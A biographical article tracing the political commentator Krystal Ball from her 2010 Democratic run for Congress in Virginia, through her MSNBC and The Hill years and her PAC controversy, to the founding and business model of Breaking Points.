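# Krystal Ball: from congressional candidate in Virginia to co-host of Breaking Points

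## Background and the 2010 campaign for Congress

Krystal Ball (born 1981) is an American political commentator of the populist left. She co-hosts *Breaking Points*, an independent news and opinion show, with Saagar Enjeti, who comes from the populist right. The populist left sets working people against corporate and party elites and wants government to shift economic power towards workers. The populist right shares the hostility to elites but combines it with conservative positions on nation, immigration or culture. In April 2026, Ball joined Jacobin's *Can Class Politics Win Again?* (2026), a live discussion in Brooklyn about why class politics stalled after Bernie Sanders's presidential campaigns.

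Ball describes the difference between left and right populism less neutrally. In a 2020 interview with Romero, *Krystal Ball on Populism in the Trump Era*, she called populism a "squishy" word and said that her own politics centred on "the multiracial working class". She said the populist right also talks about workers, but defines them more narrowly and sets some of them against others. But she thought the two sides could still work together on trade deals, union rights, bringing supply chains home and withdrawing troops from Afghanistan. People on the populist right are unlikely to describe themselves as she does, but these shared causes help explain how a show with one host from each camp can work.

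She did not call herself a populist when she first ran for office, as a Democrat in Virginia in 2010.

### Early life and work

Ball grew up in King George County, Virginia, about 60 miles south of Washington. Her mother was a teacher. Her father, a physicist at the Navy's weapons research centre in Dahlgren, chose her name after writing his dissertation on crystals. During the campaign, Ball described her family's history as one of hard work and public help. She wrote in a questionnaire for Blue Virginia, a Democratic blog, that her father was the son of a union coal miner, spent part of his childhood in a trailer and earned his doctorate with the help of government scholarships. "They didn't have to do it alone," she wrote of her parents and grandparents.

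Ball went to Clemson University on a swimming scholarship, then transferred to the University of Virginia, where she earned a degree in economics. She became a certified public accountant and worked for CGI, a federal contractor, on accounting software for the US courts. She then helped found a small educational software company. The business took her to East Liverpool, Ohio, a former centre of the American pottery industry in a region that had lost most of its steel jobs. UVA Today quotes her describing that time as "most influential for me, politically".

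As a student, Ball never joined the Young Democrats, and after college she was mostly glad to find a decent job, according to *After the Scandal* (Fischer, 2012). Fischer writes that Ball turned to politics because of what she saw in East Liverpool and the birth of her daughter in 2008. Ball emphasised her daughter's birth in her campaign. She told Bailey (2009), in *Krystal Ball*, that as a new mother she had realised how little control she had over the schools, hospitals and environment her child would depend on.

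### The district and the nomination

Ball entered the race in the spring of 2009, aged 27. Virginia's 1st congressional district ran from Fauquier County, west of Washington, through the rural Northern Neck to Yorktown, near the mouth of the Chesapeake Bay. According to Campaigns & Elections' *Tips from the Trail*, no Democrat had represented the district since 1977, but there were grounds for hope because John McCain had carried it by only 3 points in the 2008 presidential election and the Republican incumbent, Rob Wittman, had served just two terms.

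Some of the first coverage was about her looks. When she launched her campaign, NBC Washington's article *Krystal Ball* nominated her for a list of the most beautiful people on Capitol Hill, joked about her name, and covered her proposals in a sentence or two near the end.

Her rival for the Democratic nomination was Scott Robinson, who had served 25 years in the Army. Ball told Blue Virginia that Robinson opposed same-sex marriage, had spoken against a public option (a government health insurance plan that would compete with private ones) and had taken no position on abortion. She also called herself "the only candidate who can win" the seat for Democrats. She estimated that beating Wittman would cost $2 million to $3 million, and said it would require Barack Obama's 2008 voters to turn out in a midterm year. She pointed to her appeal to young voters and to the national donors and hundreds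 of volunteers she had already attracted.

Robinson withdrew on 30 March 2010. A retired soldier who had donated to Robinson wrote an angry post on the Democratic community site Daily Kos. He or she called the two platforms "almost indistinguishable" and said the party had thrown away a candidate who could walk into any veterans' hall in a district with nine major military installations. The post also complained that Ball had won over party insiders at wine-tastings, hired a Los Angeles public relations firm and drawn 88% of her donations from outside Virginia. If Ball had described Robinson's positions correctly, the criticism of the platforms was unfair. The complaint about out-of-state money was stronger, since Ball had cited her national donors as a reason to choose her.

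### The platform

Ball put education first in her platform. She supported charter schools, which are publicly funded but operate outside the ordinary district system, and alternative certification, which lets people become teachers without the usual training. She also wanted more technology in classrooms and six-figure salaries for teachers. On ethics, she proposed a lifetime ban on lobbying by former members of Congress, a ban on gifts from lobbyists, fuller disclosure, and an independent commission to investigate and audit the influence of special interests.

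When Blue Virginia asked about her ideology, Ball called herself a "pro-growth progressive". She would have voted for a robust public option, with a surcharge on wealthy Americans if the health bill needed one, and for a carbon tax with the revenue returned. She supported same-sex marriage and abortion rights. Gun control was the only major national issue on which she saw no clear disagreement with Wittman. Her favourite Virginia politician was Senator Mark Warner, a moderate whom she praised partly for making Virginia "the most business-friendly state".

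A Jacobin profile that Finkelstein reposted in *The Revolution is Coming, Hear It Roar!* (2019) places this campaign "closer to Obamaism than the economic populism she would later embrace". That seems right on inequality. Ball already cared a great deal about it, and she wanted strong unions, affordable daycare and free or nearly free community college. But she called education "the ultimate equalizer" and blamed failing schools for part of the widening gap. She wrote that inequality would shrink only through new jobs in fields where the United States led the world, such as software, renewable energy, nanotechnology and genomics, and that workers in the district could train for them. Her focus then was on helping people move up, but ten years later, in the interview for the Jacobin profile, she focused on the power of the people at the top. "You start with class," she said, and she described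 the deepest divide in the country as one between workers whom employers treat as human beings and workers whom they treat as "disposable commodities".

Ball's ethics proposals changed least. Her 2009 proposal to ban former congressmen from lobbying was already close to a general attack on corporate money in politics. In her first television advertisement, according to Daily Kos' *Could Krystal Ball pivot off a minor scandal* (2010), she promised to cut congressional pay and make sure the banks repaid their bailout. In 2010, though, candidates of both parties were running against Washington. A student columnist who favoured the incumbent, Wittman, complained in The Weekly Ringer's *Opposing Viewpoints* that her pamphlets on the subject sounded much like his.

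Ball's explanation to Romero was that she had always stood on "the left edge of where you were allowed to be" among Democrats until Sanders "gave you permission to think bigger". Her 2010 platform partly supports this. A public option and a carbon tax were bold positions in a conservative Virginia district, but her support for charter schools and admiration for Mark Warner were nowhere near the party's left edge. She does not seem to have adopted them reluctantly, since she worked in education and ranked it as her top issue.

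### The money

Ball refused contributions from political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money to influence elections, leaving individual donors and her own savings to fund her campaign. Early on, she ran a contest in which the supporter who raised the most for her could win up to $50,000 towards student loans. Ball said in an interview with Jacobin that the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which supports the party's House candidates, put her through what it called "rolodexing", in which staff went through a candidate's phone to see whether she knew enough wealthy people to raise $200,000 or $300,000 at the start.

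By 30 June 2010, Ball had raised $752,073 and Wittman $927,927, according to NPR's *Candidates racy photos raise sexism privacy issues* (2010). Her later reports to the commission, collected in ProPublica's *KRYSTAL BALL FOR CONGRESS OCT QUARTERLY Filings*, its *PRE-GENERAL Filings* and its *POST-GENERAL Filings*, bring her total to about $1.06 million. Roughly a quarter of that was her own money. Davis (2010) reported in *Republicans have lead in campaign money* that by mid-October she had lent the campaign more than $260,000 and taken back about $36,000.

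By 13 October, according to Davis's figures, Ball had spent $861,839, more than Wittman's $821,734. But Wittman, who had received $1.2 million by then and did accept PAC money, had $493,912 left for the last three weeks, about twelve times as much as she had.

### The photographs

On 5 October 2010, four weeks before the election, two conservative blogs published private photographs of Ball taken at a costume party six years earlier. The national press, which had mostly ignored the race, reported on them within days.

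Most of Ball's advisers told her to say nothing and wait. Siobhan "Sam" Bennett, who ran the Women's Campaign Forum, told her to respond at once and call the attack sexist. Bennett was drawing on a study that the polling firm Lake Research Partners had done for her group. It found that a sexist attack badly damages a woman's candidacy, but that she regains the lost votes and gains some more if she immediately calls the attack sexist. Ball took Bennett's advice.

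In her first statement, on 6 October, Ball blamed Wittman's side. She wrote that the day before, she had begun radio advertisements criticising him for not debating, and his campaign had called the stations to ask how much airtime she had bought. Hours later, a blogger "with close ties to my opponent's campaign" posted the pictures, according to her statement in NBC Washington's *Krystal Ball Condemns GOP for “Smear Campaign”*. Her argument relied on the timing and the blogger's alleged ties, and did not show that Wittman knew about the release. His spokesman said he was "adamantly opposed" to it and had asked bloggers to take the pictures down. A week later, Ball told NPR she believed that someone she knew at the party had given them to the blogger.

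Ball complained of a double standard, comparing herself with Scott Brown, the Massachusetts Republican who had posed for a magazine centrefold as a young man and had still recently won a Senate seat. CBS News' *Krystal Ball* reports a Fox News interview in which she pointed out that Brown had even said the pictures helped a little. She made the same complaint about the treatment of Republican women she disagreed with, including Sarah Palin and Christine O'Donnell, and set it out at length in a Huffington Post essay, "The Next Glass Ceiling".

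Some critics replied that similar pictures would have hurt a man too. The comparison with Brown is imperfect, since he had posed for publication and Ball's pictures were leaked, but that difference arguably helps her case because he chose the exposure and suffered less for it. Karen Finney, a former spokeswoman for the Democratic National Committee, thought that Ball had a legitimate point but should be careful about overdoing it, and advised her against comparing herself to Hillary Clinton, as the essay had.

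Her other argument was about age. People of her generation had "lived much of our lives online", she told NPR, and more and more of them would be running for office. If old pictures could shame them out of a race, she argued, many would never enter one. She had ended her statement of 6 October by urging young women in that position to "Run for office." On the Sunday after the election, The New York Times ran a feature on candidates and their digital pasts, for which it interviewed the technologist Anil Dash. *Facebook and Skeletons* (Dash, 2010) records that he too had expected politicians to face their "Facebook skeletons", but "in 20 years, not in two years". Ball was still making the argument in 2018, when a California councilwoman faced a similar attack. Manchester's *Krystal Ball* reported her saying on air that women who run now expect this and "are refusing to be shamed in the public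 square".

### The result

Wittman won on 2 November with 135,564 votes (63.87%) to Ball's 73,824 (34.78%). Gail Parker, an Independent Green, took just over 1%. Republicans gained about 60 House seats nationally that night, including three in Virginia, according to The Flat Hat's *Wittman blows out Ball while Republicans roll* (2010). Ball lost by 29 points, whereas Wittman's Democratic opponent in 2008 had lost by 15, according to The Hill's *Dem candidate fires back after racy photos surface*. The 2008 House result is a better guide to how Republican the district was than McCain's narrow margin there.

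Accounts differ on whether the photographs cost Ball votes or won her some. According to the Jacobin profile, they finished off her campaign. Ball told Campaigns & Elections that a poll her campaign took two weeks afterwards showed her gaining, and that 80% of voters who had seen her in the media said it had improved their impression of her or left it neutral. Bennett passed on an estimate that she had gained 8 to 10 points. Both women had an interest in saying that she had gained support, and the 80% figure combines voters she had won over with voters who were indifferent.

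In the spring, months before anyone had published the photographs, an angry Robinson supporter on Daily Kos predicted that Democrats would lose the district by "something like 65-35", which was almost exactly the result. Techdirt's *Are 'Indiscreet' Images On Social Networks Really Having An Impact On Elections?* (2010) argued more generally that the candidates who lost in similar cases that year would probably have lost anyway.

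Ball told donors that contributions had jumped after the photographs appeared, with many small sums coming from women around the country, according to The Hill's *Scandal nets Virginia candidate donations, marriage proposal*. Her filings are consistent with that account, showing that the campaign took in $137,191 between 14 October and 22 November, compared with $110,614 from July through September. Some rise is normal just before an election, and these totals can include loans, so the photographs probably account for only part of the increase. They also made her known well outside Virginia, and she was then invited to appear on cable news.

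## Television, a first book and a political committee, 2011 to 2018

After Ball lost, the programmes that had interviewed her about the photographs kept inviting her back to talk about politics. In *Meeting Krystal Ball* (Balu, 2020), she calls what followed an "accidental media career". In 2011 she became a regular contributor to MSNBC, a liberal cable news channel, which billed her as a "Democratic strategist" although she had little political experience beyond her own campaign.

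Ben Pershing of The Washington Post profiled Ball that September. Washingtonian's *MSNBCs new 3 PM show The Cycle demonstrates its overreliance on pundits* (2012) quotes his description of one booking. Ball received the day's topics about two hours ahead and read a few articles on her phone. She was booked to discuss the jobs figures but had to be ready for anything from Libya to labour policy. In March 2013 she told The Women's Eye that having to know something about everything had been daunting at first but very good training.

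She also had to unlearn the habit of repeating talking points. She told Fischer in 2012 that this was the safest approach for a politician, but that a pundit should be unpredictable and say something provocative enough to be remembered. She named her colleague Al Sharpton, the civil rights activist who hosted an MSNBC programme, as a role model because he put his causes first. "My goal is not to be on TV," she said, "my goal is to have an impact." She did not rule out running for office again.

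### The Limbaugh boycott

In early 2012, Ball launched a website calling for a boycott of companies that advertised with Rush Limbaugh, the country's leading conservative radio host. Limbaugh had called Sandra Fluke, a law student, a "slut" after she spoke to Democrats in Congress in favour of insurance coverage for contraception. ThinkProgress, a liberal news site, counted more than 50 advertisers that dropped the show. Other activists were pressing the same companies, so it is hard to tell how many left because of Ball. Limbaugh apologised to Fluke but stayed on the air.

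Ball had fought back in much the same spirit over her own photographs, but this time she was defending someone else, and her target depended on advertising.

### The Cycle

On 25 June 2012, Ball became one of four hosts of *The Cycle*, a new daily programme on MSNBC. Her co-hosts were Touré, an author and culture critic, Steve Kornacki, a political writer at Salon, and S. E. Cupp, a conservative columnist. Mediaite's *MSNBC Introduces New 3PM Show The Cycle* reports that the four were to take turns leading the discussion. The show filled the 3 pm hour, which was vacant because MSNBC had moved another host to 4 pm to replace Dylan Ratigan, who was leaving the channel.

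Steve Friedman, the executive producer, called *The Cycle* "basically a dinner party show", according to The Recovering Politician's *Krystal Ball and her "Cycle" Co-Hosts Open Up*. Fischer thought it was closer to a college seminar than to a cable shouting match, and noticed that it was aimed at a young audience; one guest was a 19-year-old feminist blogger. In one of her own segments, called "Krystal Clear", Ball admitted to liking Ayn Rand, a novelist who championed unrestrained capitalism, but complained that Republicans such as Paul Ryan had taken their enthusiasm for Rand too far. Ball later used the same title for a web programme aimed at young women and mothers, which she described as the most rewarding work of her career so far, according to Adweek.

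Washingtonian was scornful of the line-up. It complained that three of the four hosts were famous only for being pundits, whereas CNN's old debate programme *Crossfire* had mostly used hosts who had worked in politics. Kornacki had said he hoped to keep the discussion from turning into "Team Blue" and "Team Red" talking points, but Washingtonian doubted that MSNBC had hired people who would manage it.

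Ball came to agree with some of this, at least about herself. She told Balu that she had been "a party cheerleader" at MSNBC who assumed Democrats were the good guys. She did dissent on some of the appointments friendliest to Wall Street and on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Barack Obama was negotiating with 11 other countries. In a 2019 monologue for The Hill, she said she had also dissented on the bank bailouts and the Keystone oil pipeline, but had been too trusting about the national security agencies.

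When Ball wanted to cover the trade agreement, her producers told her that people did not really care about it. She recalls this in Robinson's *Krystal Ball on How To Fix American Politics and Media*, an interview from after the 2024 election. She thinks the producers assumed viewers didn't care about trade because nobody they knew did, not because they were hiding anything. Donald Trump then made bad trade deals a main theme of his 2016 campaign.

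Kornacki left in March 2013 for a weekend programme, and Ari Melber, a correspondent for The Nation, replaced him. Cupp left in June for a revived *Crossfire*, and Abby Huntsman, whose father Jon had run for the Republican presidential nomination, replaced her as the conservative co-host. Ratings were uneven. The first episodes drew about 425,000 viewers, but the audience fell to 233,000 on one day in June 2013.

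### "Don't run, Hillary"

On 11 February 2014, Ball used her segment to ask Hillary Clinton not to run for president. Her case was mostly about inequality. She said that only 28% of Americans thought the country was heading in the right direction and that 67% were dissatisfied with how wealth was distributed. She argued that corporate profits had soared while working people got almost nothing from the recovery, which left one economy for a small educated elite and another for everybody else.

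Ball argued that Clinton was the wrong person for such a moment because she was too close to those who had benefited from it. Talking Points Memo's *MSNBC Host* quotes her two main examples, that Clinton had sat for six years on the "rabidly anti-union" board of Walmart and had recently taken $400,000 for two speeches at Goldman Sachs. Ball wanted Senator Elizabeth Warren or someone like her to run, and feared that Clinton's candidacy would keep such people out.

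Clinton's Goldman Sachs speeches were better evidence than her seat on Walmart's board, which she had left in 1992, more than 20 years earlier. The Goldman Sachs money was recent, and Bernie Sanders attacked her over it in the 2016 primaries. Ball spoke more gently than her later retelling suggests. She said on air that she deeply respected Clinton and had come to "a difficult realization". In 2023 she told the podcaster Joe Rogan that her message had been that Clinton "sold out to Wall Street" and that people were going to hate her, according to Barrett Media's *Krystal Ball Says MSNBC President Had To Approve Commentaries About Hillary Clinton*.

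MSNBC broadcast the monologue and posted it on its website. Ball told Rogan that someone then took her into an office, praised the monologue and said that everything was fine, but that the network's president, Phil Griffin, would have to approve any further commentary on Clinton. She had described the same rule in the 2019 Jacobin profile that Finkelstein reposted, adding, "That's not a normal thing." Her story has been consistent, though no one else involved has confirmed it in any of these accounts.

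Ball also acknowledged to Rogan that the rule may have affected what she later said about Clinton, because she did not want trouble with her boss. If so, Griffin could have influenced her commentary without rejecting a script.

### The end of the show

MSNBC announced on 30 July 2015 that it was cancelling *The Cycle* and two other daytime opinion programmes. *The Cycle* aired its last episode the next day. Griffin told staff in a memo that the afternoon hours would move towards live, breaking news. Mediaite's *MSNBC Cancels The Cycle, Now with Alex Wagner, and The Ed Show* includes the full memo. Ball, Huntsman and Touré were leaving the network, and Melber was staying as its chief legal correspondent.

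Ball blames Andrew Lack, who had become chairman of NBC News that April. In her 2019 monologue, she called him "the guy who fired me" and said he had come to rid the network of its liberal lean. She suspected that he and other executives found it awkward at cocktail parties to be associated with a channel that was pro-union and critical of trade deals.

Some evidence supports her version. According to TheWrap's *MSNBC Cancels ‘The Cycle,’ Abby Huntsman and Krystal Ball Out*, *The Cycle* had recently led all of MSNBC's daytime programmes among viewers aged 25 to 54, the group advertisers pay most to reach. Low ratings are therefore a weak reason for dropping it. Ed Schultz, the network's most pro-union host, lost his job in the same week. But Huntsman, a conservative, lost hers too, while Melber and Alex Wagner, who also hosted cancelled programmes, kept theirs.

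The change had also begun before Lack arrived. Pew Research Center's *As 2016 election looms, MSNBC shakes up its programming strategy* (2015) reports that Griffin promised more original reporting at the end of 2014 and cancelled two other opinion shows in February 2015. MSNBC was struggling against its competitors, and nearly all its opinion programmes were liberal, so any turn to straight news would put liberals out of work. Nothing connects the cancellation to the Clinton monologue, which had aired 17 months earlier.

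### *Reversing the Apocalypse*

Clinton lost to Trump in November 2016. Ball's first book, *Reversing the Apocalypse: Hijacking the Democratic Party to Save the World*, came out in 2017. In it, she argues that Democrats should return to the economics of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's 1930s programme of public works, labour rights and social insurance, and support much more government intervention in the economy than they had in recent decades.

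Robinson, who admires the book, summarises its lessons from the defeat. Democrats had no good economic message, dismissed people's pain instead of addressing it, and did not understand what drew voters to Trump. Roosevelt had done better on all of this. He explained on the radio what he was doing and why it was taking time, and his public works left bridges and parks that people could see. In the interview, Ball called the New Deal a successful programme for fighting fascism. She argued that people will defend democracy if it has delivered something to them personally.

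The book is also about contempt. Ball had moved to Kentucky, a heavily Republican state, and she told Robinson that hearing how leading Democrats talked about the people there was one of the things that "radicalized" her. In the book, she describes someone who sent her a nasty email during the 2010 campaign, received a polite answer and ended up volunteering for her. She also tells of advising a friend in television not to tweet about knowing more about Paris than about rural America, after the friend asked whether to do so.

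She had moved far from her 2010 platform. She no longer thought it was enough to help workers move up, and wanted the government to change the terms on which they worked.

The New Deal is an encouraging precedent, but it would be hard to copy. Roosevelt took office when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and he had larger majorities in Congress than any recent Democratic president. His coalition also depended on segregationist Democrats in the South, which makes it an awkward model for the multiracial working-class politics that Ball wants.

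Other Democrats drew different lessons from losing to Trump. Robinson mentions the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who argued after the 2024 election that the party had given in too much to left-wing groups, and that inflation was turning voters against governments everywhere. Ball and Robinson responded by pointing to Mexico, where the governing party won that year despite inflation. Ball credited minimum wage increases that outpaced prices. Mexico is a good counterexample to the claim that inflation makes every government lose, but it is weak evidence of what would win an election in Ohio.

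Few people seem to have read the book when it appeared. Ball joked to Robinson that he might be the only one.

### The People's House Project

In May 2017, Ball founded the People's House Project, a PAC meant to get more working-class Democrats into Congress. She raised money for it, although she had refused PAC money as a candidate. Its stated mission was to support working- and middle-class House candidates in the Midwest and Appalachia, where Trump had done well. Such candidates were likely to fail the "rolodexing" that Ball had gone through in 2010.

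A Vox headline described the plan as one to "un-Pelosi the party", a reference to Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic leader in the House. In *Krystal Ball doesn't want 'to un-Pelosi the Democratic Party'*, Ball agreed with Craig that the headline was misleading.

Her best-known candidates were Randy Bryce, a former ironworker in Wisconsin, and Richard Ojeda, a state senator and military veteran in southern West Virginia. Ojeda had voted for Trump in 2016 and said so, which put off many Democrats. He also supported the state's striking teachers. Ball told Jacobin that he already knew what to say to voters there, so she could not have taught him.

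The group ran into trouble over its accounts. In February 2018, the Washington Examiner's *Krystal Ball's Democratic PAC gives less than 3 percent of money raised* reported that the group had raised nearly $120,000 in 2017, paid $69,500 of it to Ball and given $3,250 to candidates, most of that to Ojeda. In May, Alex Roarty of the news service McClatchy reported that Ball had by then raised $445,000 and paid herself $174,000, including $104,000 in the first three months of 2018. The group had spent nearly $22,000 supporting its dozen candidates, some of whom had received only a single $1,000 donation.

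Ball replied that the large payment in early 2018 was back pay. She said donations to the PAC came irregularly, so she had waited until it had money to collect her 2017 pay. The PAC was her only job, and she said her pay was comparable to other PAC directors'. She also rejected the comparison with donations to candidates, because the group was not meant to be a "direct conduit" for money. She said it gave candidates advice and that she was in effect a manager for each of them.

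Candidates and campaign officials supported her account of the advice, telling Roarty that Ball was the person they went to with all kinds of problems and that most of them could not have afforded the consultants who usually guide a first campaign. Ojeda called her support "a godsend".

Her reply answers part of the criticism, since back pay explains why so much money went to her in one quarter, but it doesn't explain the size of the total. The $174,000 averages nearly $16,000 a month over the 11 months from the group's founding to the end of March 2018, which is a lot for a small organisation with uncertain income. The advice was evidently real and useful, but donors to a PAC for working-class candidates could reasonably have expected more than 5% of their money to support those candidates directly, unless Ball had told them otherwise.

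Some prominent Democrats cut ties with the group, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Top Dem Donors Cutting Ties With Krystal Ball Org Over 'Scam PAC'*. The group took in $275,535 from April to June 2018, according to ProPublica's *The People's House Project, Inc. July 2018 Quarterly Report* (2018), but less than $30,000 in the rest of the year. The reports about Ball's salary may have frightened donors away, but she had also returned to daily broadcasting that summer and had less time to raise money. At the end of December the group had $2,117 in the bank and owed $44,749, according to ProPublica's *The People's House Project, Inc*.

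Ojeda and Bryce both won their primaries and lost in November. But according to Jacobin, Trump voters in Ojeda's district shifted further towards the Democrats that year than those in any other district in the country, partly because he had supported the teachers' strike.

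## Rising and the founding of Breaking Points, 2018 to 2026

Ball returned to daily broadcasting in June 2018, when The Hill, a Washington newspaper that covers Congress, launched a morning web show called *Rising*. The Hill had hired her that January as the progressive in a left-right pair of hosts. Her first co-host was Buck Sexton, a conservative radio host. She knew the format from *The Cycle*, which also had a conservative co-host.

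Sexton left in June 2019, and Saagar Enjeti replaced him. Enjeti, about ten years younger than Ball, had been White House correspondent for the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. The Daily Beast's *Two Hosts Exit The Hill’s Popular Web Show ‘Rising’* describes him as a protégé of Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host. Ball and Enjeti spent much of their time attacking their own parties, often for the same reasons, unlike the Democrat and Republican on a conventional debate show, who each defend their party.

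*Rising* came out every weekday in about eight recorded segments. Each host delivered a monologue, called a "radar", which the two then discussed. The show covered outsiders such as Bernie Sanders and Andrew Yang favourably in the Democratic primaries and was hard on Joe Biden and Pete Buttigieg. Its coverage of the debate on 14 January 2020 drew more than a million viewers, according to the magazine Paste. By that October, The Hill's YouTube channel had about 1.2 million subscribers and 1.5 million views a day, though some viewers came for the channel's other videos.

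### *The Populist's Guide to 2020*

In early 2020, Ball and Enjeti published *The Populist's Guide to 2020: A New Right and New Left Are Rising*. It collects 20 monologues by Ball and 19 by Enjeti, all broadcast on *Rising* since July 2019. Its four parts cover the decline of working-class life, the media, identity politics and theories of change, and Ball and Enjeti co-wrote an introduction to each. Siman (2020), in an admiring review for the blog Naked Capitalism, reports that the book reached the top ten of Amazon's new releases.

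The hosts shared a complaint about what they called the "plutonomy", an economy in which growth goes to the wealthy and businesses make their money by serving them. Citigroup had used the word in reports to its investment clients in 2005. Ball told Siman that she learned it from a Wall Street analyst who advised investing in luxury because only the wealthy had money to spend. In the book, the beneficiaries are mostly college-educated professionals who expect sushi at 2 am, and large numbers of exhausted, badly paid workers deliver it.

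Ball and Enjeti also agreed about identity politics, which the book calls "the sop thrown to working class people to keep them in line". Ball told Siman that bigotry was real but that both parties used identity to keep voters without giving them anything. She said Republicans appealed to white identity, while Democrats told people that at least they weren't racists. She thought it mattered for children to see a black president, but she wanted much more than a change in the race or sex of the people in charge. Enjeti put more of the blame on the left. He said corporations sponsored anti-racist causes to avoid answering for the damage they had done to workers. But many workers face discrimination in hiring and pay, so class-based politics cannot treat it only as a distraction.

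They disagreed about what should replace the plutonomy. Ball wanted Sanders's programme, while Enjeti was a Trump supporter who strongly opposed socialism. They also argued on air about foreign policy and about using the military against protesters. *The Populist Pundits* (2020), Dustin Guastella's review in the socialist magazine Jacobin, praises the book's attack on liberal elitism but concludes that only one of its authors, who must be Ball given the magazine's politics, has the solutions an unequal society needs.

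Ball continued to support Sanders after his campaigns ended. After the 2024 election, she discussed a Trump advertisement that described Kamala Harris as "for they/them" and Trump as "for you". Some Democrats concluded that the party should retreat on transgender rights, but Ball told Robinson that the better question was why voters so readily believed that Harris did not care about them. She argued that the same attack would have failed against Sanders, whose cultural positions are at least as far left, because people trust him to fight for their material interests.

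Sanders has never faced a presidential general election, so nobody can test that. Ball had a better example in Andy Beshear, the Democratic governor of Kentucky, who vetoed anti-transgender bills in a conservative state and still won a second term. She credited his work on jobs, teachers' pensions and health care, and his habit of explaining his decisions to the public almost daily during the pandemic. But Beshear first won by only about 5,000 votes, against an unpopular incumbent, and he is more moderate than Sanders.

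### Can the populist left and right work together?

Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, thought the book's central idea was a serious mistake. Ball and Enjeti had written of a single working-class uprising that included both Trump's election and Sanders's campaign, but Robinson said the left should have nothing to do with right-wing populism. Ball answered in a monologue on *Rising* that the left gained nothing from isolation or from refusing to engage, and that she and Enjeti debated their differences fiercely. She also asked why Enjeti should be "beyond the pale" when Democrats who had supported wars and sold out workers were acceptable.

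Robinson replied in Current Affairs' *Debating The Right Versus Collaborating With Them* (2020) that he too believed in engagement and had gone on *Rising* to argue with Enjeti. He objected to making the right's views look milder than they were. Ball had pointed out that Robinson admitted agreeing with 80% of what Enjeti wrote in the book, but Robinson said this was only because the book avoided immigration, climate change and racism. He imagined a socialist and a fascist in a bar who agree that liberals are weak and the media lie, until the fascist brings up immigrants and the ethnic majority.

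He also questioned whether the populist right was populist about economics. The book presented higher taxes on the rich as common ground, but Trump's first big law had cut those taxes. Enjeti had named Senator Josh Hawley as a pro-worker Republican, but Hawley had opposed raising Missouri's minimum wage to $12 and had supported a law that weakened unions.

Robinson made the stronger argument about politicians in this exchange. Ball defended talking to the right, which he had not attacked, and she did not show that Republicans in office would vote for the policies she wanted. Her argument is stronger when applied to voters. A Trump supporter who dislikes bad trade deals and foreign wars may be open to a left-wing argument about them, and is more likely to hear one on a show that also has a host he trusts. Robinson wanted to persuade those voters too, but he wanted to do it by telling them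 plainly that the right's economic promises were false.

Ball has since moved somewhat closer to his views. In their interview after the 2024 election, she said that comparing Trump to Hitler was correct and spoke of the "false siren song of Trumpism". She had once doubted that many Sanders supporters had switched to Trump, but now thought they had. She hoped that *Breaking Points*, which she still co-hosted with Enjeti, could help win some of them back.

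Current Affairs' *How Leftists Should Debate in Mainstream Spaces* (2022) recommends Ball's appearance that June on Bill Maher's HBO show as a model for leftists arguing in hostile company. She kept returning to economic inequality when Maher tried to turn the conversation to the culture war.

### Leaving The Hill

Ball and Enjeti announced on 28 May 2021 that they were leaving *Rising* to start their own show. In a video about the decision, they said they wanted to join the independent media and fund their work through viewer subscriptions.

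Mediaite's *Outgoing HillTV Hosts Dish on Corporate Media* reports that Ball said on the podcast *Useful Idiots* that it was hard to keep criticising corporate media from inside it. She had always been uncomfortable with The Hill taking advertising from Koch Industries, the American Petroleum Institute and others.

Enjeti described complaints about him that went to his bosses at The Hill. After he said on air that Maxine Waters would chair the House Financial Services Committee until the day she died, her staff, according to Enjeti, called the head of The Hill and said he had threatened her life. He thought they knew that The Hill's reporters needed access to her. He said TikTok made a similar complaint after he criticised former Republican aides for going to work there. The Hill was running advertisements from Huawei, another Chinese company, and he began to worry about what would happen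 if TikTok bought some too.

Mediaite's report gives no example of The Hill stopping a story. Enjeti acknowledged that such things had crossed his mind, and he blamed the advertisers and the nature of corporate media more than his employer. Ball had described much the same pressure at MSNBC over her commentary on Hillary Clinton.

In *The fall of Rising*, a gossip column in The Spectator, an unnamed source told Cockburn that managers often vetoed guests and topics, and that the hosts had also fought with The Hill over their contracts. One grievance was that they could not mention their other projects on the show. Both had podcasts, and Ball had appeared on Enjeti's to make the case for left populism in *The Realignment Ep. 24*. Enjeti also complained on *Useful Idiots* about "petty" rules on guests, which partly supports the source's account. Ball and Enjeti wanted both editorial freedom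 and the ability to own and promote their work, which they gained by leaving.

### How the business works

*Breaking Points* launched on 7 June 2021. Enjeti apologised that day for technical problems in sending out the first episode. By 11 June the show had 285,000 subscribers on YouTube, and within a week it was the most popular political podcast in the country. Ball and Enjeti started with an audience that The Hill had helped them build.

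A year later, Cal Newport described a visit to their studio in *The Rise of the Internet's Creative Middle Class*, published in The New Yorker. They leased space in downtown Washington and had a $60,000 camera system and a control room. They employed eight hourly contractors, whereas The Hill had a full-time staff of 30. Their running costs were about $1 million a year. Newport found that they were already getting more views than *Rising*.

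About 10,000 people were then paying for the show. These premium subscribers received full episodes without ads, while everyone else could watch clips on YouTube or listen to the podcast. Subscribers now also get question-and-answer sessions and the second half of each Friday episode, according to the Breaking Points members' page.

Newport saw the show as late proof of an idea Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, proposed in 2008. Kelly argued that an artist with 1,000 "true fans", each spending $100 a year, could make a living on $100,000 a year. The critic Jaron Lanier asked where these artists were, and Kelly's readers could find hardly any. Newport thought people had since become used to paying for things online, through newspaper subscriptions and services such as Netflix.

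If 10,000 subscribers alone had to cover costs of $1 million, each would need to pay $100 a year, which is Kelly's figure. But Kelly was thinking of people without access to television or newspapers. Ball had spent years on television before she asked anyone to subscribe, and Newport thought the hosts' many appearances on Joe Rogan's podcast had helped them too. Newport conceded that most people who try to make a living this way will fail.

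Newport asked whether Ball and Saagar Enjeti wanted to raise venture capital, build a network of shows and sell it, but they had no interest. Ball said she had wanted to get away from bureaucracy and managing staff. The two paid themselves roughly what The Hill had paid them, and without outside investors they kept control of what went on the air.

The show earns money from advertising as well as subscriptions. In 2022 most of its revenue came from premium subscribers, and some came from advertisements on YouTube and the podcast. A year later, Semafor's *Elite podcasts struggle while the podcast masses thrive* reported that the show had "thrived on programmatic ads", which automated systems buy and place without any deal between the host and the advertiser. Both accounts can be true, since advertising may have grown quickly from a small base.

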